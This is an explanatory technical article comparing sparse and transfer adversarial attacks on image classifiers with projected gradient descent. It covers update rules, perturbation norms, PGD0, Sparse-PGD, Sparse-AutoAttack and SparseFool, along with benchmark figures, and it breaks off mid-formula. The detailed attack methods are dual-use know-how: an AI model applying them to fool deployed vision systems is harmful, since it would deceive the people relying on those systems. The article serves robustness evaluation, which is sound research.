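# Sparse and transferable adversarial attacks on image classifiers, compared with projected gradient descent

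## How projected gradient descent works and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, this means a picture altered so that it gets the wrong label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives a typical case. The network VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but it puts the bird in another class after an attack that changes each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), describes earlier work by Szegedy and others in which a single altered picture often fooled several networks with different designs or training data.

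To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A 224×224 colour image has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 entries, normally scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per entry, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255. An attack alters this list, and the perturbation is the altered list minus the original.

Researchers attack image classifiers to measure their robustness, most commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes nearly every pixel value by a tiny amount, using the model's gradients to choose the direction of each change. Sparse attacks change only a few pixels, often drastically. Transfer attacks are developed on one model and then tested on another. Comparing either kind with PGD is difficult because the attacks have different limits on how much they can change an image and assume different access to the model.

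### The PGD update

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

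Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update for one step of PGD as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each entry in the picture, the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 rates at once.

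The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size, so every entry with a nonzero slope moves by exactly the step size α. This follows from the attack's limit on how far each entry may move. Over a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each entry's slope times its movement. If the only rule is that no entry may move by more than α, this sum is largest when every entry moves by the full α in its own uphill direction, however shallow the slope.

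The projection Π takes an image outside the permitted region and returns the nearest image inside it. When the limit is a maximum change ε per entry, the projection clips each entry to within ε of its original value. For example, if an entry starts at 100 out of 255, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, four uphill steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. Clipping also keeps every entry between 0 and 255, so the result remains a valid image.

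PGD does not begin at the original picture. It begins at a random point within the permitted region, and a careful tester restarts it from several such points and keeps the most damaging result. (The word "descent" comes from the convention of minimising: going up the loss is going down its negative.)

Two older attacks are closely related to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the clean picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated that step many times with a small step size and clipped after each one. They called this the basic iterative method, but most later papers call it I-FGSM. It is the same procedure as PGD with sign steps, except that it starts from the clean picture instead of a random start. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM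 as essentially PGD, and papers do not always use the two names strictly.

Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with an iterated version of it on a network called Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest limit tested, 2 levels out of 255. Raising the limit hardly improved the attack until the limit reached 32, because a single step adds noise of the full permitted strength everywhere, which ruins the image at large limits. The iterated attack found finer perturbations and fooled the network more often at limits below 48. The extra computation was modest, since their rule for the number of steps gives 10 steps at a limit of 8 when each step is one level.

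PGD owes its standing to experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. The loss has many separate peaks, so an uphill search could easily end on a poor one. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The peaks it reached lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but had almost the same loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a model which resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples generated against it.

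It is a conjecture based on two small datasets and one kind of limit, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Plain PGD is no longer the strongest gradient attack of its type. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks under the same cap on computation and scored each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any of the attacks. Under a per-entry limit on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which reduces its step size during the run, scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while the basic iterative method scored 94.6%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Many evaluations therefore replace PGD with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes APGD.

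### Four ways to size a perturbation

Every attack needs a limit on how much it changes the image, and four measures of that change are most common. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed entries, though for images researchers usually count pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour channels change.

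The choice of measure largely determines what the perturbation looks like. Suppose a linear classifier takes an input with two entries and computes a score as 3 times the first entry plus 1 times the second, and the label flips once the score has risen by 6. Each of the three changes below raises the score by exactly 6.

| Change to the two entries | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 3.0 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
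| (1.8, 0.6) | 2 | 2.4 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

An attacker who wants the smallest ℓ∞ size changes both entries equally. The second entry contributes little, but changing it doesn't increase the ℓ∞ size as long as the first entry changes at least as much. Under ℓ2, the best change is proportional to the weights, in a ratio of 3 to 1. Under ℓ0, the attacker changes only the entry with the largest weight, and the same change also has the smallest ℓ1 size. Each row has the smallest value in its own column but not in every column, so which perturbation is smallest depends on the measure.

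In a real image, each entry must stay between 0 and 1. If the first entry in the example could move by only 1.7, it would contribute 5.1 of the 6 points, and the second would have to move by 0.9. A sparse attack on a real image faces the same limit, so it changes more pixels until the label flips.

The ℓ∞ measure also helps explain why changes too small to see can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear score has n entries with weights of average magnitude m, moving every entry by ε in the right direction raises the score by ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε, but its effect grows with the number of entries. They used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to attack a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM gives the strongest attack within the limit for a linear model but only an approximation for a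 deep network, which is why PGD takes many small steps.

A perturbation that changes fewer pixels can still have a larger ℓ2 size. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets all 50,176 pixels change. If every entry changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 size is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. If only 251 pixels change, half a percent of the image, but each of their 753 entries can move anywhere between 0 and 1, the ℓ2 size can reach the square root of 753, or about 27.4. Around 49 such pixels would be enough to match the dense perturbation's 12.2.

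Those are maximums, and the sparse one is hard to reach. An entry in the middle of its range can move by at most 0.5, so if all 753 entries started there, the ℓ2 size could reach only about 13.7. The order reverses under ℓ1, where the dense perturbation can reach 4,722 and the sparse one 753. For a linear score, the 251 pixels would therefore need weights more than six times the average to change the score as much as the dense attack does. A sparse attack depends on finding such pixels, so much of its design concerns how to choose them. None of the four measures captures how noticeable a change is to a person, so researchers use separate similarity scores for that.

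Zhong and Liu (2024) stress in *Sparse-PGD* that an ℓ1 limit does not guarantee a sparse change, even though it favoured the same change as a pixel limit in the two-entry example. The usual ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so an attacker can reach that limit by moving every entry by almost one level in 255. Attacks that must be sparse therefore need a limit on the number of pixels changed.

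PGD is poorly suited to a limit on the number of changed pixels. The regions defined by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits are convex, meaning that the midpoint between any two permitted perturbations is also permitted. A one-pixel limit does not have this property, because the midpoint between a change to pixel A and a change to pixel B changes both pixels. Zhong and Liu note that PGD0, a version of PGD that projects onto a pixel limit, very often gets stuck at poor local maxima for this reason.

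### Fixed limits, smallest changes and what counts as success

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester sets ε in advance, and the attack raises the loss as far as it can within that limit. A minimum-size attack has no preset limit and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Either kind may be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular label.

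For fixed-budget attacks, researchers report the attack success rate or robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For minimum-size attacks, they tend to report the mean or median perturbation size. Researchers can convert between these measures with some extra work. Cinà and colleagues ran fixed-budget attacks at a series of limits to find the smallest limit that sufficed for each image. In the other direction, the robust accuracy at any limit ε is the share of images whose smallest known perturbation is larger than ε.

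Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that testers should report this whole curve, since the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the ℓ2 limit from its customary value, 17 of the 20 defended CIFAR-10 models in AutoAttack's ranking moved by five places or more. Most papers still report one limit per measure. AutoAttack's customary limits are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These limits allow different amounts of change. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so a model's scores under the two limits are weak evidence of which measure it handles better.

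Robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation within the limit that would fool the model. Such a miss can't be distinguished from the absence of any such perturbation using the accuracy figure alone. Gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack, causes these misses and makes the model look more robust than it is.

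Papers define attack success rates differently, so the definitions need checking before results are compared. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole test set and count an image the model already got wrong as a success with a perturbation of size zero. This gives a success rate of 55% and a robust accuracy of 45%. A paper that counts only the 90 images the model got right would report a success rate of 50% for the same attack. The gap widens for defended models, which often lose some accuracy on clean images. If a model is right only 60% of the time, an attack that does nothing scores 40% by the first method.

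### What the attacker can reach

Computing ∇L for the PGD update requires the model's weights, and an attack with access to them is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It says such attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to study them is to test systems against the worst case. Attacks without access to the gradients are black-box attacks, and there are two quite different kinds.

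In the query setting, the attacker submits images to the model and adapts each one based on the outputs so far. The model may output a confidence score for each label or only the top label, which gives the attacker much less information. According to Zhong and Liu, query-based sparse attacks usually need thousands of queries to find one adversarial example.

In the transfer setting, the attacker makes adversarial examples without using the model under attack, called the victim. They run a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and rely on the result fooling the victim too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, covers more than a hundred such attacks. It used a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. I-FGSM, run for ten steps, fooled the surrogate on 99.6%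 of the pictures but fooled another network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. One-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% but VGG-16 on 54.6%. Iterating had fitted the perturbations to peculiarities of the surrogate, a problem that momentum and other changes to the update reduce.

That benchmark's limit of 16/255 is twice the value in the worked example above and four times AutoAttack's usual limit on ImageNet. On a 224×224 image, it allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 24.3. A transfer attack's success rate at 16/255 therefore can't be compared directly with a white-box attack's success rate at 4/255.

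A model can be much more accurate under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transferred ones. A defender who tested only with transferred examples would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about 18 percentage points.

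### Units of cost

The computation a gradient attack uses can be measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the model's output for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. FGSM needs one of each, and 100 steps of PGD need about 100 of each. Counting steps is less reliable because some attacks restart several times or search for their own settings, and some code uses two backward passes to compute gradients that could share one. Cinà and colleagues therefore capped every attack at 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which allows 1,000 steps for a simple attack.

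The effort of a black-box attack is measured in queries, where one query is one picture submitted and one answer received. Scionis and colleagues, like Cinà and colleagues, use the word for any forward or backward pass. They report that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries under an ℓ2 limit, but many of those are gradient computations, which a black-box attacker cannot perform. A sparse black-box attack with 5,000 queries therefore does not require less work than AutoAttack in any useful sense.

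An attack's running time depends on the code and hardware as well as the attack itself. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 runs under ℓ∞, the basic iterative method took 692.3 seconds for 999 forward and 989 backward passes, while PGD, from a different software library, took 281.8 seconds for 1,000 and 990. Both ran on V100 graphics cards. Scionis and colleagues used a much newer H100, so their timings cannot be compared directly with AttackBench's. Implementation can also affect an attack's strength. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one library's APGD scored 97% on the AttackBench measure and the original authors' code scored 39.1%, and the two used different loss functions by default. Researchers who report beating APGD therefore need to specify which implementation they tested.

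Some transfer attacks also require one-off training of a second network, a generator, which then produces a perturbation in a single forward pass. The generator needs far less computation per image than PGD, but a table of seconds per image omits its training time. Whether it is faster overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to perturb. A generator that took ten hours to train would have to process about 36,000 images before it saved time over an iterative attack that takes one second per image.

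## Limiting PGD to a few pixels: PGD0 and Sparse-PGD

Ordinary PGD limits the change to each entry, so it uses a sign step that moves every entry equally far and projects by clipping. An attack limited to k pixels has to replace both the step and the projection. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) does this with PGD0, which takes a gradient step and then undoes all but the k largest pixel changes. PGD0 is quick, but once it has selected a pixel, it rarely swaps that pixel for a better one. Sparse-PGD, described by Zhong and Liu, reduces this problem by choosing the pixels separately from their colours.

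### The PGD0 step and projection

One step of PGD0 is:

z = xₜ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Pₖ(z)

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, gives every step an ℓ1 size of η. Entries with steeper slopes move further, whereas the sign step moves them all equally far. The difference matters because the projection Pₖ ranks pixels by how much they change, and equal moves would provide almost no basis for ranking them after a single step.

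Zhong and Liu ran PGD0 with a very large step size, η = 120,000/255, or about 471. One step moves the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by an average of 0.15 each, or 39 of the 255 levels.

The projection returns the valid image closest to z that differs from the original in at most k pixels. Croce and Hein found an exact way to compute it without trying every set of k pixels. They first clip each pixel's colour to the range from 0 to 1 and then calculate a gain for each pixel:

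φᵢ = ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the original colour of pixel i, zᵢ is its colour after the gradient step and cᵢ is that colour after clipping. The gain is how much the squared distance to z falls if pixel i takes its clipped colour instead of its original one. The projection keeps the clipped colours of the k pixels with the largest gains and resets the rest to their original colours.

Clipping can change the ranking of pixels. Suppose a gradient step moves one greyscale pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.8. The first is clipped to 1, so its gain is 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. The second isn't clipped, so its gain is 0.4² = 0.16. With k = 1, the projection keeps the second pixel, even though the step moved it less.

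Croce and Hein tested PGD0 with 20 steps and 10 random restarts on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST it was the strongest attack they tried at limits of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10 it beat SparseFool, an earlier gradient-based attack, and came close to CornerSearch, their own black-box attack. PGD0 took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.6 for CornerSearch. However, it has to run again for each pixel limit k, while one run of CornerSearch covers all of them.

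PGD0 did worse on larger images. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine, it succeeded on 39.3% of images with a limit of 100 pixels, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. It took 13 seconds per image, far less than CornerSearch's 953 but only slightly less than SparseFool's 17.

### Why the choice of pixels freezes

The set of k-pixel perturbations consists of one piece for each choice of k pixels. Within a piece, the colours of those pixels can vary freely, so the piece is convex and an ordinary gradient search works well. The union of the pieces is not convex, and choosing 20 pixels out of 1,024 gives about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ pieces.

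When only one pixel may change (k = 1), the attack can move gradually from changing pixel A to changing pixel B only by first returning to the original image, which undoes all of its increase in loss. A projection can switch directly from A to B, but only if a single step gives B a larger gain than A.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels, A to D, with no limits on their values, and the attack may change only one. The perturbation so far is (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0). If we ignore step scaling, adding the gradient gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0). The projection keeps only the largest change and returns (0.6, 0, 0, 0), although the gradient for B is four times the gradient for A. If the gradient stays the same, the next step gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0), and the projection returns (0.7, 0, 0, 0). The projection resets B to zero at every step while the change to A keeps growing,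 so the attack never switches to B.

A larger step would fix this particular case. If the attack multiplies the gradient by η, B overtakes A when 0.4η > 0.5 + 0.1η, that is, when η exceeds about 1.67. This is presumably one reason PGD0's step is so large.

Even so, the average CIFAR-10 entry moves by only 0.15 per step, while a selected entry may already have changed by as much as 1. A new pixel therefore needs a gradient well above average to replace one that has moved that far. On a 224×224 colour image, the same η gives an average movement of only 0.003, less than one intensity level. This may partly explain why PGD0 does badly on large images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a sparse attack and retests several others, ran PGD0 with this step size on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. With a limit of 50 pixels, the model kept 48.2% robust accuracy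 against PGD0 and 3.7% against one version of Sparse-PGD.

### How Sparse-PGD works

Sparse-PGD first appeared in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, by Zhong, Huang and Liu, and Zhong and Liu later extended it to patches and other groups of pixels. It writes the perturbation as a product:

δ = p ⊙ m

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The array p holds a proposed change for every colour entry, and the mask m holds a 0 or 1 for every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, p has 3,072 values and m has 1,024, since the three channels of a pixel share one mask entry. Pixels where m is 0 still have values in p, but these have no effect on the image until the mask entry becomes 1.

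**Selecting the pixels.** The attack updates the mask m indirectly, through a continuous score, m̃, for each pixel. It passes the scores through the sigmoid function σ(m̃) = 1/(1 + e^(−m̃)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It then sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest results and to 0 for the others. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it affects only the gradients, not the current selection of pixels.

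**Updating the colours.** The attack computes ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to every entry of the perturbation, including entries outside the mask. It then takes a sign step on p:

p ← Π( p + α · sign(gₚ) )

This is the PGD step from the ℓ∞ case, except that the only limit is the valid colour range. The default α is 0.25, so an entry can cross the whole range in four steps.

There are two versions of the gradient gₚ. The projected version uses ∇L ⊙ m, which is zero outside the mask, so only the colours of the selected pixels change. The unprojected version uses ∇L ⊙ σ(m̃), which can be nonzero at any pixel. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the sign of gₚ, the weighting by σ(m̃) has no effect, and every entry of p where ∇L is nonzero moves by α. The unprojected version therefore also prepares colours for pixels that the mask may select later. Zhong and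 Liu describe this as a choice between exploitation and exploration. They took the idea of updating unselected pixels from methods for pruning neural networks, which update the importance scores of all the weights, including those that are pruned.

**Updating the scores.** A small change in the scores usually leaves the same k pixels on top, so the true derivative of the mask is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. Sparse-PGD gets around this by computing the gradient as though the top-k selection were not there:

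g = ∇L ⊙ p ⊙ σ′(m̃)

The attack sums the result over a pixel's three channels. The pixel's score rises if slightly enlarging its proposed change should raise the loss. For a pixel outside the mask, the sum estimates whether switching it on would help the attack.

The attack then divides g by its Euclidean length and multiplies the result by a step size β. The default β is a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, which is 8 on CIFAR-10, so a typical score moves by about 0.25 per step. Very high and very low scores move less, because the sigmoid's slope σ′ is 0.25 at a score of 0 but less than 0.007 at a score of 5. If the length of g falls below 2 × 10⁻⁸, the attack leaves the scores unchanged.

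**Restarting the mask.** If the model still gives the right label and the mask has not changed for three iterations in a row, the attack replaces all the scores with new random ones but keeps the colours in p. The attack stops when the model gives a wrong label or after a maximum number of iterations.

### Which change repairs the freezing

The continuous scores solve the problem in the four-pixel example. Suppose the scores start at (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and rise by (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0) at each step, again leaving out the scaling. After one step they are (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0), and the mask still selects A. After two steps they are (0.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0), and the mask selects B. The top-k selection never resets the scores of unselected pixels, so B's score can build up while A is still selected.

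Even with continuous scores, the mask can get stuck. The gradient depends on the current perturbation, and the attack may reach a set of pixels where no small change in the scores alters the ranking, even though a very different set would fool the model. The random restarts are meant to handle this case. The choice between projected and unprojected gradients affects which pixels are selected only indirectly, through the colours used in the score update.

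Zhong and Liu tested these parts by adding them one at a time to PGD0. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations, using the projected gradient and a limit of 20 pixels. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate colours and mask | 58.0% |
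| Continuous mask scores | 33.9% |
| Random restarts of the scores | 18.1% |

On its own, separating the colours from the mask made the attack weaker, probably because a binary mask resets every unselected pixel to 0 after each step, as PGD0 does. Adding the continuous scores then lowered robust accuracy by 24.1 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 15.8. The experiment tested only one model and added the parts in only one order, so it doesn't show what restarts would do without the scores.

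In the 2026 retest, PGD0 with 100 restarts of 100 steps each still left 15.1% robust accuracy on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left 6.3% and 5.8% with the same number of steps and the same limit of 20 pixels. This suggests that many restarts don't make up for PGD0's weaker way of choosing pixels.

The exact settings matter much less. On the network from the ablation, Zhong and Liu varied α between 1/16 and 1, and robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6%. Varying β over the same multiples gave 18.1% to 21.0%. Varying the wait before a restart from one to ten iterations changed the result by at most 0.4 points.

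*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) provides more direct evidence that choosing the pixels is the hard part. Zhong, Huang and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbations from a single step of Sparse-PGD. They then attacked it with new one-step perturbations, scaling the colour changes by factors from 0 to 1 while keeping the same pixels. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, compared with 77.5% on clean images, and at full strength it was 90.4%. A stronger attack that could search for other pixels reduced accuracy to 0%. The single step had picked the wrong pixels, and weakening the changes at those pixels did little to help the attack.

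### Iterations and running time

Zhong and Liu compared Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, the strongest black-box attack in their tests, at 20 to 10,000 iterations. They let the attacks change 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 200 pixels on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Below about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger on the undefended models and on most of the defended ones. Its lead was larger on ImageNet-100, where there are far more pixels to choose from. Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 iterations.

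Counting iterations overstates this advantage, because each iteration of Sparse-PGD needs a forward and a backward pass, while each iteration of Sparse-RS needs only a forward pass. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that measure, 1,000 iterations of Sparse-PGD take about as much compute as 3,000 of Sparse-RS.

PGD0 is a fairer comparison because it uses the same passes per step as Sparse-PGD. Zhong and Liu gave it one untargeted run and nine targeted runs per image, each with 300 steps and five restarts, for a maximum of 15,000 steps. On the network from the ablation, robust accuracy was 37.1% under PGD0, compared with 18.1% and 18.6% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD with 10,000 steps.

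They also timed the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 20 pixels and batches of 500, on an NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics card. SAIF, in the table below, is another white-box attack that separates colours from a mask, but it uses a different optimisation method to update them.

| Attack | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 42 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 45 |
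| Sparse-RS | 59 |
| SparseFool | 92 |
| SAIF | 122 |
| CornerSearch | 604 |
| PGD0 | 750 |

These times come from attacking a network trained against Sparse-PGD. Each version of the attack failed on more than 80% of test images, so it ran for all 10,000 iterations on most of them. On a weaker model, the attack would finish early on many images.

PGD0's running time is little guide to the method's speed. Even if PGD0 used all 15,000 steps on every image, each step took about 12 times as long as a Sparse-PGD step, although both need one forward and one backward pass. Most of the difference must come from the projection or the code around it.

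The retest found a similar effect with Sparse-RS. On an NVIDIA L40, the projected version of Sparse-PGD took 117 to 172 seconds for 1,000 images on three CIFAR-10 models that were easier to fool. The official Sparse-RS code took 277 to 423 seconds for the same number of iterations, despite needing about a third as much computation in the network.

### Patches, rows and columns

Zhong and Liu extended the attack to groups of pixels by scoring each possible group. For rows or columns, the attack selects the highest-scoring ones and fills the mask along their whole length. For patches, it scores every position where the patch fits, which is 900 positions for a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image. A transposed convolution then places a small template of zeros and ones at each selected position. The template can have any shape, such as a star or a letter. To update each group's score, a convolution adds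 up the gradients of the pixels in that group. The limit applies to the number of selected groups, so overlapping patches waste some of it, but the waste was under 5% with fewer than five 3×3 patches. Patches need much smaller steps than scattered pixels. On a network trained against scattered-pixel attacks, one 5×5 patch left 26.7% robust accuracy with α = 0.0125 but 58.1% with α = 0.25. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the projected version left 1.7% with one 5×5 patch, while a version of Sparse-RS adapted to patches left 7.5%.

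### Sparse-AutoAttack

Neither version of Sparse-PGD is stronger on every model, and Sparse-RS beats both on some defended models. Zhong and Liu therefore combined the three into Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. Later attacks skip images that have already fooled the model, and only images on which all three attacks fail count towards robust accuracy.

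Sparse-RS is a random search that keeps a change only if it improves the attack. *Sparse-RS* (2020) reports that the method beat every white-box attack in its comparison on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 24 pixels, even though it uses no gradients.

The ensemble leaves out AutoAttack's momentum, adaptive step sizes and alternative loss function because Zhong and Liu found that they did not help under a pixel limit. It also leaves out targeted attacks, because a longer untargeted run was stronger for the same number of backward passes.

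The ensemble of Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD was meant to use about as much computation as AutoAttack, but it can use considerably more. An image that survives all three attacks takes 40,000 passes for the two versions of Sparse-PGD and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. The total of 50,000 is more than six times the maximum of 7,566 that Scionis and colleagues reported for AutoAttack under an ℓ2 limit.

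The retest in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* supports combining the attacks, because each of the three was the strongest in the ensemble on at least one model. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, on five of the models.

| Model and pixel limit | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended, 5 pixels | 23.5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
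| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks, 20 pixels | 15.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | 85.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended, 50 pixels | 48.2 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 55.1 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 |

The network trained against Sparse-PGD stands out because its robust accuracy is 80.3% when tested with both versions of Sparse-PGD but not Sparse-RS, 19 points higher than with the full ensemble. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and attribute it to the non-convex set of permitted perturbations, since projecting an update onto this set often sends it in a very different direction from the gradient.

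The retest attributes the problem instead to Sparse-PGD moving to every new perturbation it computes, whether or not the loss has risen. This is reasonable in ordinary PGD, where each step is small and the gradient predicts its effect fairly well. But adding a pixel in Sparse-PGD can change its colour by the full range in one step, and the gradient may predict the effect of such a large change poorly. In the retest, the correlation between the gradient's prediction and the actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, and it was negative on two models trained against Sparse-PGD.

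A simplified calculation from the same work shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of those are useful. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels are useful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

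To test this, the retest introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to propose swaps but keeps a swap only if it improves the loss. When GRS accepted every swap, the attack was weaker, and robust accuracy was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher across five CIFAR-10 configurations. This is good evidence that the acceptance rule matters a lot, though the experiment removed the rule from GRS rather than adding it to Sparse-PGD.

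GRS needs at most 20,000 passes per image, less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum. Across 18 combinations of model and pixel limit, it was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack on eight and significantly weaker on one, the CIFAR-10 network in the table that was trained against ℓ2 attacks. GRS's designers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Sparse-AutoAttack also still misses adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, also counting the images on which GRS succeeded lowered robust accuracy from 61.3% to 56.3%.

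## Finding the fewest pixels that change a label: SparseFool and σ-zero

PGD0 and Sparse-PGD need a pixel limit in advance, while minimum-size attacks look for the fewest changes that flip each image's label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early example, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). JSMA computes how each of the model's outputs responds to each entry of the image, then builds a saliency map that scores each entry by how far changing it would move the image towards a chosen wrong label. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the attack alters the most promising pixel and repeats the process until the model gives the chosen label or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed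 4.02% of the entries on average, or about 32 of 784. It scales badly because it searches over pairs of entries. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs, and a 224×224 colour image has about 11 billion.

### Replacing the boundary with a plane

A model's decision boundary is the set of images for which its top two labels tie. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) relies on earlier findings that this boundary is fairly flat near ordinary images. A plane can approximate the boundary where it is flat, so finding a sparse perturbation becomes a linear problem like the earlier example with weights of 3 and 1.

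To find the plane, SparseFool first runs DeepFool, an older dense attack that moves an image towards the boundary in steps and stops once it has crossed. The resulting image, x_B, is close to the original in ℓ2 terms and lies very near the boundary. SparseFool then computes:

w = ∇f_new(x_B) − ∇f_old(x_B)

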